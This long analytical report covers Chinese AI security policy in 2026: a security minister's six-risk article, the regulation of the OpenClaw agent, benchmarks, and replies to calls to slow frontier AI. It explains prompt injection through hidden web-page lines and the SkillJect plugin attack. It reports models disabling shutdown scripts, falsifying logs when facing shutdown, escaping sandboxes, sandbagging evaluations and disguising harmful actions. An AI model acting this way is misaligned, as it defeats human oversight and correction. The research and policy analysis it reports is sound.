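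Chen's ministry runs both foreign intelligence and the secret police, and it answers to the Party's top political-legal body (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). But he published his article in the journal of another agency, the CAC. It appeared on the journal's WeChat account and in issue 8 of 2026 (etnet, *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰*, 2026). If the journal is monthly, that was the August issue, and Chen had probably finished writing before American AI executives called in September for slower development. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Bloomberg, in Business Standard, 2026) reports no mention of those calls in the article and no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

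Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprints the opening paragraph of Chen's article, which calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. Chen then quotes Xi's instruction to hold firmly to the initiative in developing and governing AI, and goes on to list the six risks.

### Political security

Chen begins with AI's "systemic" effect on political security. As evidence, he says that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products, and the country's daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. He says "hostile forces" can now use deepfakes, generated text and pictures, and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which he describes as "public-opinion war" and "cognitive war" against China.

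The numbers don't support the claim very well. They work out to about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than a person could read, so businesses and automated programs must account for much of the total. They measure how far AI has spread through the Chinese economy, but a foreign propagandist could make a fake video with a foreign model and post it without using any of these services. Chen doesn't describe a case in which a propagandist used them.

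The minister is mainly concerned about a change in cost. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, a former American diplomat's translation blog, describes the danger as persuasive, varied and apparently human text that is cheap enough to produce on an industrial scale. Variety matters because a censor can find ten thousand copies of one rumour by matching the words, but ten thousand different versions are much harder to catch. In a New York Times report, which appeared in Spanish as Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the simpler example of a fake announcement by Xi that spreads before anyone can correct it.

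The CAC's existing rules do little about this. They apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in China, while Chen is describing people who are outside the country or run a model privately.

### Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and automated attack

On cyberattacks, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He presents them as signs that attack and defence have entered a new stage, marked by "vulnerability industrialization", full automation and "AI versus AI". Some countries and organisations, he writes, can now find software flaws quickly and in bulk, combine them into an attack path and carry out complex hacking tasks. He sees a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure, the legal category that covers networks such as power, finance and transport.

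The linking matters because a single attack can take several steps. To reach a power company's switching equipment, an intruder may need one flaw to enter the office network, a stolen password to move around inside it, and another flaw to cross into the control system. Each step used to take a specialist, and failure at any of them could end the attempt. If a model can find the flaws and plan the route, the attacker needs fewer specialists and can try many companies at once.

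Martin points out that Chen does not allege that anyone has used either model against China. Chen argues instead that China's networks are in danger because American firms have built such systems. This is reasonable thinking for a security service, but it leaves open who the attacker would be. Deterrence and counter-intelligence are suited to a tool that only a few governments control, while a tool that lowers the skill required for everyone is also a crime problem, and one that the United States shares. Chen raises both possibilities, writing about what "some countries" can do and about falling technical barriers and costs.

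In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the statement they signed, which warned that non-state groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year and asked governments to respond together. Chen agrees with them about the technology and shares their concern for critical infrastructure, but he describes the American models as part of the threat.

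Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, sees the article as a message to Washington. He told the New York Times that Beijing was drawing a red line before the AI talks expected ahead of Xi's visit on 24 September, and that it would never trade data sovereignty and political security for international safety agreements. The article names American products, which supports Gao's view that the ministry sees foreign models as an active threat. There is less support for his view that the article is a deliberate signal, because it ran in a numbered issue of a domestic journal and Chen quotes instructions to Chinese officials throughout its opening.

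### Espionage, and leaks that Chinese users cause

Chen describes three ways AI makes secrets harder to keep. Foreign intelligence agencies use automated web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chinese users send sensitive material abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. Open-source agents also have security weaknesses. Chen's example is the "lobster", the popular name of OpenClaw, an agent that spread quickly in China in the first half of 2026 and could let outsiders take over a device or expose its owner's data.

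Only the crawlers and profiling tools require a foreign spy. In the other two cases, a Chinese official or engineer exposes the information by doing something convenient. Chen says this has caused large-scale leaks but gives no figure. The complaint is still logical, because a model hosted abroad must receive a document to summarise it, and the user cannot check what the company keeps.

Profiling is more of a change for a counter-espionage service, because much of what crawlers collect is not secret. A job advertisement, an equipment tender and a researcher's publication list may each be harmless, but an analyst who combines thousands of such documents can work out what a laboratory is building. AI makes this easy, so a ministry that guards only classified files will miss part of the problem.

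### Monopoly, with computing power as the weapon

The risk Chen calls monopoly concerns American technology policy. He names no country here, although he names companies' products in the passage on cyberattack. He writes that "relevant countries" have built up advantages in basic theory, model architecture and core computing power, and that in the name of national security they draw up entity lists, impose technology controls, dominate industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems. He says this prevents other countries from buying advanced equipment or improving their own technology, and splits the global supply chain.

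Bloomberg observed that the complaint repeats Xi's July objection to stretching the concept of national security. The complaint also matches a brief supply-chain clause in TC260's Framework, but Chen ranks it with cyberattack as one of six main dangers.

Chen's objection to closed-source systems is hard to reconcile with his fear of Mythos. Releasing the weights of such a model would also give it to criminals, while keeping it closed leaves China dependent on another country's choices. But a network's owner can use the same model to find and repair the network's flaws, so a country without access to the best models is less able to defend itself. Chen does not state this reasoning in the list, but it would make his two views consistent and explain why a state security minister cares about industrial standards.

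### Social governance

The entry on social governance raises concerns similar to those of EU regulators. Chen worries that opaque algorithms and "poisoned" data, meaning false or harmful material that someone plants in a model's training data, could amplify existing prejudice, and that misuse of personal information could damage public trust. Chen also says that it may be hard to establish who is responsible for an automated system's decisions, and that laws, ethical principles and institutions keep falling behind AI's development.

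Chen mentions no enemy in this passage. It is also the vaguest of the six, with no case, figure or named system, which suggests that its subject is further from the ministry's daily work than the others. But he later asks for legislation on the research, development, use and supervision of AI, which is a practical response to his point about the law lagging behind.

### The Iran conflict as evidence about war

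Chen's evidence on military AI is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He lists five uses of AI in it: combining intelligence, supporting decisions, recognising targets, supporting combat and shaping what people believe. He writes that AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and that whoever uses algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative.

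This is the only risk for which he cites a real conflict. He lists what AI was used for, but not how often it chose the right target, how much time it saved or what harm its mistakes caused. He concludes that such systems provide an advantage, which gives China a reason to build them as well as to fear them. The entry does not discuss human control of weapons, an issue Chinese diplomats raise abroad.

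### Where loss of control would have been

金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints all six risks at length. In each, the danger comes from hostile people, careless users, rival governments or slow institutions, and none of the six is loss of control. The New York Times noted this difference from the American debate, which had centred on whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity.

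Some of Chen's phrases come close to describing a loss of human control over AI. "AI versus AI" implies that machines will act faster than people can supervise them, and an opaque algorithm is hard to correct. Even with OpenClaw, though, he fears that a person will seize the agent remotely, not that the agent will disobey its owner. TC260's box of cases, published a day later, includes models that disable their own shutdown scripts, a behaviour that Chen's list does not mention.

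Chen left loss of control off his list even though he knew the leadership's line. He reviews Xi's statements on AI governance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. By then Xi had told the Shanghai conference to improve measures against loss of control. Xinhua, the state news agency, had also published a commentary on that speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), which discusses preventing AI from slipping out of control and turning against human well-being.

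The simplest explanation is that the ministry's job is to counter spies and other enemies, so it describes AI risks in those terms and leaves model behaviour to TC260 and the laboratories. The list is therefore poor evidence that the Party as a whole dismisses loss of control. The New York Times called the article the most senior and detailed account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks, which is fair if that means risks from adversaries. TC260's catalogue is a better guide to how Beijing ranks all the risks it recognises.

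The omission could still matter in practice, because the two kinds of danger call for different responses. A security service facing a hostile state wants secrecy, speed and domestic suppliers, while researchers dealing with a model that hides its abilities need time for tests and a way to tell other countries what went wrong. If a Chinese laboratory found that its newest model could avoid shutdown, a safety researcher would want to warn foreign colleagues, but a state security officer working from Chen's list could reasonably see the same report as intelligence about China's most advanced system.

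### Remedies, and computing power as a defence

Chen first calls for the Party's overall leadership and closer coordination between departments. China Daily's account also includes stronger security reviews. Chen then proposes a supervision platform to monitor AI security risks and give early warning. He says officials should study trends, judge the dangers of new technologies, close loopholes promptly and publish regular guidance for companies and government departments.

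Chen's next proposals concern technology. He wants more research on basic principles, computing chips, application software and the development frameworks that engineers use to build and train models. He also wants China to speed up building national and local data pools and the networks that link computing centres under the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which sends computing work from crowded eastern cities to data centres in the west. He then calls for new laws, public education and international cooperation, and for opposition to "hegemonism and technological barriers".

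Computing power therefore appears among both the risks, as an advantage that other countries hold and can deny to China, and the remedies, as something China must produce and connect for itself. A country that makes its own chips is less vulnerable to an entity list, and it can process sensitive documents with its own models instead of sending the documents abroad. It would also have the machines to search its networks for flaws before an attacker does.

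Self-reliance helps much less against political rumours, because a propagandist needs few chips and can use someone else's. It also creates new targets. A national data pool is more valuable to spies than many separate databases, and linked computing centres are the kind of infrastructure that Chen expects automated attackers to go after. China will have to protect these networks as it builds them, which would give the security services more to do.

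### What changed from the earlier warnings

Five months earlier, on 15 April, Chen had published a long essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises the essay's six categories of threat: foreign-backed subversion, "hegemonic coercion", separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. The essay discussed AI alongside energy, minerals and shipping straits. Chen already used the Iran conflict as evidence, with almost the same list of military uses, and wrote of AI's impact on "future warfare and human civilization".

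By September, Chen was describing most of the other threats in terms of AI. Subversion now meant deepfakes and automated accounts, coercion meant chip controls, and espionage meant crawlers and careless use of foreign chatbots. Separatism and terrorism, which have no special connection with AI, no longer had their own categories. The references to two named American models and the proposal for a supervision platform were new. In April Chen had wanted national security work to move from reaction towards early warning and "proactive shaping", and the September plan applied the same idea to AI.

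Chen called for self-reliance even earlier. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 essay for the tenth anniversary of the holistic national security concept, he urged greater technological independence and better tools against foreign sanctions.

The ministry began warning the public about AI in 2023. It explained data poisoning in 2025, and in June 2026 it covered "AI relay stations", intermediaries that pass users' requests on to AI models. In these notices, the ministry asks people to be careful. The September article is for officials. It also covers data poisoning and foreign AI products, but as part of a national programme backed by laws, chips and a monitoring system.

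### A threat assessment, or a claim to a role

The article is uneven as a threat assessment. The passage on cyberattack is the strongest, because independent scientists had reached a similar view of the technology months before, and the New York Times could cite a hacking tool that a small team in California had revealed the previous week. The account of leaks is plausible. On propaganda, Chen makes a good argument about cost but supports it with figures about something else. He raises the same concerns in April and September, which suggests they are settled rather than drawn up for the occasion.

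Chen's list can also be read as a bid for a larger role for his ministry. The CAC already has a strong hold on AI safety, and Chen used its own journal to describe AI as a field of hostile forces, spies and war, most of which are his ministry's business. His remedies would also give the ministry a role, since security reviews and early warning depend on intelligence about foreign threats, and regular guidance would extend the notices it already issues. According to *人工智能赋能网络空间安全*, a paper by computer scientists Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, AI-driven attacks and the state's demand for security are changing what government, research institutes and companies do and how they deal with one another. Those changes would give a minister who wanted a larger role good reason to speak up.

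But Chen does not openly bid for more powers in the article. He asks for coordination under the Party, and the CAC is unlikely to have printed an attack on its own authority. The journal may just as well have invited him, since the CAC gains when a senior colleague says that AI needs stricter supervision. The institutional reading explains the selection and order of the risks better than it explains the risks themselves, which may be real even if the ministry has an interest in them.

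The best test of the effect of Chen's article would be who runs the supervision platform. If the CAC does, the article will have strengthened an existing regulator. If the Ministry of State Security does, or if it gains a role in the reviews that companies must pass before launch, AI developers will answer to that ministry. Its published list of AI risks begins with the Party's enemies and omits the behaviour of the models themselves.

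## AI agents: rules, testing and emergency plans

When Chen Yixin warned officials in September 2026 about OpenClaw, the software nicknamed the "lobster", other Chinese agencies had been dealing with it for seven months. Regulators responded to it first with warnings and then with a national policy, and they are now preparing a compulsory standard. Most of these rules apply to products that the public uses, but some of the most worrying behaviour has come from models that companies were still testing.

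### How OpenClaw spread, and who had to stop using it

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a computer. It carries out the model's instructions by running commands, opening files and controlling the web browser. Because it has system-level permissions, it can do almost anything its owner could do on the same machine. China's AI Industry Alliance (中国人工智能产业发展联盟, 2026), a state-backed body of companies and research institutes, called it the world's most active agent framework, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese cloud companies sped up its spread by offering one-click installation.

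On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried the first official warning, which concerned certain versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March the emergency-response centre CNCERT listed four dangers, according to Concordia AI: hidden instructions in web pages, misreading of the user's intent, malicious plugins and known software flaws. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

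Hidden instructions work because a language model reads everything as one stream of text. Suppose an official asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contains a hidden line telling the agent to send the contents of the documents folder to an outside address. The model can't reliably distinguish the official's request from the hidden line. A chatbot that followed the hidden line might write something odd, but OpenClaw can open the folder and send the files. OpenClaw can also do damage without an attacker. CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or a company's core production data.

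Central regulators then restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). Local governments and technology companies were already using it widely. Beijing could act quickly because it can give orders to its own agencies and companies, but it only advised private users. The state did not give up on the technology, however. The alliance's guide lists government services, finance and manufacturing among the sectors that were running pilots, on private systems cut off from outside networks and with as few permissions as possible.

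### The May 2026 policy

On 8 May the CAC, the planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued a policy on the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents. The agencies define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, and they make safety the "bottom line" for developing agents. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published a bilingual text of the policy.

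They also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. This is a more modest risk than the power-seeking AI in TC260's 2025 scenario. It presumably covers a working agent that does things its operator did not authorise and cannot easily stop. According to Xinhua, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, similarly told a security conference that summer that the risk had grown from "technical failure" to decisions that get out of control, and that nobody had settled who is liable when an agent signs a contract or exceeds its authority.

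The agencies want developers to become better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from an agent's "non-compliant" behaviour. Lawyers writing on the legal website Mondaq give an example of such behaviour: a customer-service agent that should only look up orders has too many permissions and starts issuing refunds. Applied to this case, the four steps might work as follows:

1. **Detect.** Monitoring software notices that an agent which never paid out money has approved 300 refunds in an hour.
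2. **Intervene.** The software pauses the agent and alerts an employee.
3. **Block.** The employee withdraws the agent's access to the payment system.
4. **Recover.** The company reverses the refunds and corrects its accounts.

Emergency response is the hardest step because some harm cannot be undone. A company can usually reverse a refund, but it cannot take back customer data that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Researchers at Tianjin University have built a system that detects incidents, guides the agent through containment and repair, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. In tests, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Because the agent carries out the repair with its own tools, the system is better suited to an agent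 that made a mistake than to one that is hiding what it did.

The four steps appear in a chapter on the technology base, where the agencies list tools they want the industry to build, though Reuters describes them as a requirement on developers. Other passages are closer to rules for products. Under these, developers should guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, and users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final decision.

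According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the whole text is a policy document, so its main legal effect will come through later standards and rules. Under the text, agents in high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves (as summarised in City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*). Recall makes sense for a service that runs on the provider's own servers, but it is much harder for software like OpenClaw, which anyone can copy.

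The same document also promotes agents. City News Service reports a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) presents the policy as a step towards using AI throughout the economy. Regulators thus have to make agents safe while other officials push for their rapid adoption. About two weeks before the document's release, China's foreign investment reviewers had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a developer of general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive.

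### Guides now, a binding standard later

Most of what Chinese bodies have since published on agents is voluntary. The table lists the main texts.

| Text | Stage | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 guide on deploying and using agents | Draft 31 March 2026, issued 1 July | No |
| Seven national standards on connecting agents | Published June 2026 | No, but the market regulator plans to make the identity-code part compulsory |
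| TC260 guide on how agents interact with each other and with tools | Draft published July 2026 | No |
| TC260 guide on developing agent systems securely | Draft 18 September 2026 | No |
| National standard on the security of agent applications | Project approved 27 June 2026 | Yes, once it takes effect |

TC260 wrote the first guide in response to OpenClaw, and the draft covered installation, configuration, use, removal and the choice of cloud service. The dates in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) show that it took three months to finalise. In the final version, which applies to agents in general, TC260 tells users to assess security before deploying an agent, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). TC260 describes such practice guides as technical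 documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance, so ignoring one is not an offence.

The seven standards on connecting agents give each agent an identity code, so that anyone receiving an order or data request from an agent can trace whose it is. Officials had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries by 21 July, etnet reported. The codes address the liability problem Zhao raised, because a bank that can't tell whose agent made a transfer doesn't know whom to hold responsible. But attackers are unlikely to apply for codes for their agents, so the scheme works only if banks and other services refuse agents that lack one.

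The mandatory standard is at an early stage, with drafting under way by September 2026. The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) approved the project, gave the drafters 18 months and told them to seek comments and hold a technical review, which puts completion around the end of 2027. Of the 29 mandatory standards in the same batch, it is the only one for which the agency ordered an English version. That fits the official account carried by Xinhua, which describes the standard as partly a way for China to gain a say in international rules on agents and calls it the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world.

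The standard should turn general principles into requirements that laboratories can test, and give regulators a legal basis for supervising agents and deciding which may enter the market. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that this would extend China's AI rules beyond content and training data to systems that act on their own.

The lead drafters are the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT. Researchers from China Mobile and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have already studied why agents break rules. They tested ten frontier models as agents in dilemmas where only a malicious act would complete the task. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors when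 they perceived a risk of shutdown, and others bent rules for the person they served. Better reasoning did not reduce the misbehaviour but shifted it from deception to breaking rules openly, with a justification.

These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the agents, so everyday rates are probably far lower. Still, if drafters require only that an agent keep a log, they will miss the agents that falsify logs. TC260 seems aware of this kind of problem. In a 90-page research report on agents, it identified 11 threats. It concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It recommended eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years.

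### The CAC's five risks

On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference, which 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports at length:

1. **Fragile technology.** Models reason in ways that people cannot follow, and a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer. This limits their use where errors are costly.
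2. **Leaps in capability.** Some frontier models have become so good at finding software flaws that defenders can no longer rely on patching. A risk of "extreme loss of control" is also appearing.
3. **Agents.** AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Wang named OpenClaw, whose permissions could let an attacker use it to cross network boundaries, launch attacks or steal secrets.
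4. **Misuse.** People can use AI to spread harmful information or to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics more easily. Wang also put job losses here.
5. **"Technological hegemony".** Certain countries use export controls to build supply-chain barriers, publish false test reports to discredit other countries' models, and spread their values through training data.

Under the second heading, Wang said that frontier models had bypassed sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, and attacked real systems outside. Wang said this called for high vigilance. The CAC was therefore treating loss of control as a present concern less than two weeks before its own journal published Chen's list, which omits that risk.

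Research supports the warning about agents. Wang said that many OpenClaw plugins, known as "skills", had confirmed security problems. In an attack called SkillJect, which AI Safety in China also describes, researchers hid malicious code in a plugin's helper script and put innocent-looking instructions in its documentation. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for crude attempts to insert an instruction. A filter that looks only for suspicious wording would miss most such plugins.

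The fifth risk could make the second harder to deal with. Sandbox escapes came to light because somebody tested a model and reported the result. If Chinese officials treat unfavourable foreign tests as smears, a foreign laboratory that finds a real fault in a Chinese model will have trouble getting them to consider it. Wang did not specify which reports were false.

### What already binds companies

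The incidents that worried Wang happened during testing, before the public could have used the model being tested. Chinese law applies mainly after that stage.

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking text. The legislature amended it in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, to add language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, and to endorse the use of AI in cyber defence. The AI clause mainly sets tasks for the state. It gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules but contains no test that a model must pass. The law's older duties, such as keeping an emergency plan for security incidents, apply to AI companies as they do to other network operators.

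Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register and pass a security assessment before launch. Article 4 requires it to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. According to Reuters, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 until the rules were final. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that regulators can also inspect a provider's training data and algorithms. This power applies only if the company offers a service to the public in mainland China.

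An invented example shows the limits. A company in Hangzhou trains a strong coding model and uses it in three ways:

- **Its engineers use it internally.** The model runs as an agent on the company's own servers, where it writes code and launches experiments. The public has no access, so the company need not register the model or have it assessed under the 2023 measures, even if the agent can reach every computer in the building.
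- **It opens a chatbot.** The company must now register and pass the assessment. Regulators may also examine the training data, months after the engineers began using the model.
- **It publishes the weights.** Anyone can now download the model. Zhao thinks that simply releasing weights "may not clearly count" as providing a service to the public. If another firm builds a public chatbot on them, that firm has to register. A criminal who runs a copy at home will not.

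Most large Chinese developers also run public services, so regulators eventually see their main models. But the regulators' assessment deals largely with content and comes too late to prevent problems during training or internal use. The coming agent standard has a similar limit because it will cover agent products and services for the public.

A newer set of measures, issued by MIIT and nine other bodies on 2 April 2026, applies earlier. It requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees and review projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The measures could cover an internal model, but the institution's own committee or a service centre it hires carries out the first review. AI Safety in China notes that the effect will depend on details officials have yet to settle, including how reviewers should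 assess risk. Ordinary liability also applies to some agents that no AI rule covers. The Mondaq lawyers warn that a company that gives an agent excessive permissions could face data-protection penalties or claims from customers.

### What CAICT tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024. The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks on the model, and safety in applications. In 2025 CAICT published results on only two subjects, hallucination (when a model makes up facts) and the security of coding models.

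For the coding tests in a November 2025 study, CAICT evaluated fifteen models from three Chinese developers, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high risk, Zhang and colleagues report. Among other things, the tests measured how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is useful because beginners, unlike experts, can't finish a partial program themselves. Regulators can use the results to assess misuse by people, but can learn little from them about what a model might do unprompted.

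CAICT released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026 and added three groups of tests. The first, frontier safety, covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The second covers particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport. The third covers agents and the platforms that host them.

The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect, because Chinese companies have had to screen what their chatbots write since 2023 but have had no comparable duty for what agents do.

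Concordia AI found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when the frontier tests would produce public results. CAICT also doesn't name the models it tests, so customers cannot find out which two coding models to avoid. Deception is also hard to test for. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built simulated workplaces to observe agents, and AI Safety in China reports that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate work. A benchmark that catches incompetent agents could therefore give its highest scores to the agents that are best at hiding their actions.

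### When prevention fails

China already includes AI in its disaster planning. In February 2025 the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In April Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking group, to set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

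The list shows that planners expect AI incidents worth watching for, but not how large those incidents might be, and it also includes data breaches. It therefore does not establish that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, as Zhang and colleagues infer. Mass monitoring is also better suited to earthquakes than to AI, because villagers can report cracks in a hillside but can't see what a model is doing inside a data centre.

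TC260 published a draft of a more detailed emergency guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. It follows the four phases that China's Emergency Response Law sets for every kind of disaster: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The guide is voluntary and written for service providers, so it leaves much the same gap as the 2023 measures.

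Zhang and colleagues, most of them based at Chinese universities, propose to fill the first two phases with "frontier safety policies", in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of ability counts as a threshold, and what it will do when a model crosses it. They want regulators to require these policies, along with tests for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

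Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. In the prevention phase, the developer commits to keeping any model with this ability on isolated machines and tells the regulator whom to call. In the monitoring phase, it repeats the test at set intervals, while companies that rent out computing power watch for copies spreading. If a copy escapes, the developer suspends access to the model and the computing companies cut off the machines the copy is using. Afterwards, investigators look for the cause without assigning blame, so that the engineers closest to the incident will be frank. The developer also revises its policy.

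An advantage of this design is that officials can agree on what to do if a test detects the ability to escape, even if they disagree about whether such an escape is likely. Chinese institutions can also work from a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" call for stronger safeguards, and its "red lines" can halt further development or release.

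AI companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary safety promises. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had done so, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. In China, 17 companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, but a Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 developers had published results of risk evaluations. Companies can also abandon policies they have published, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should make such policies compulsory.

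Making the proposal mandatory would not solve all its problems. Its thresholds depend on reliable tests, and TC260 has itself reported that some models lower their performance when they detect an evaluation. The response phase also assumes that someone can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights.

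## Beijing's answer to the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

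Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it, but Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Chinese officials, newspapers and executives responded within a week. Because the essay combined a safety plan with measures to hold China back, a Chinese refusal could mean that Beijing doubts the danger, or only that it dislikes the terms.

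### The proposal and its terms for China

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, and give them the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

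Pacing in this sense means taking longer over each advance, without stopping. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study real models to learn what goes wrong. He writes that models in 2023 were too weak for a pause to have taught anyone much.

The terms for China follow from a limit that Amodei puts on the slowdown. He argues that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian governments allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). With an eight-month lead, American companies could spend at most eight months on extra safety work. If Washington halved the speed of Chinese progress, catching up would take sixteen months, and the American companies could spend twice as long.

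Amodei therefore wants the United States to sell China no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants the government to prevent unauthorised distillation, and he wants AI companies to tighten their security so that model weights are harder to steal. He predicted that these measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

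### The Chinese replies

The foreign ministry replied twice. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, made the "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" remark on 14 September, when a journalist asked him about the essay. He also said that AI affects the "well-being of all humanity" and that countries should develop it openly and inclusively, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. NDTV Profit describes this as resistance to a slowdown. In the sentences that news organisations quoted, however, Guo objected to the way Amodei had argued and to the confrontation with China, and did not mention the pace of development or dispute that AI could escape control.

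The next day journalists asked about American researchers' warnings instead of Amodei's plan, and Guo was much more receptive. According to PTI, he said AI was developing "at an incredible speed" and governments should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role. The ministry seems to agree that the danger is real but not to accept a remedy designed by an American company.

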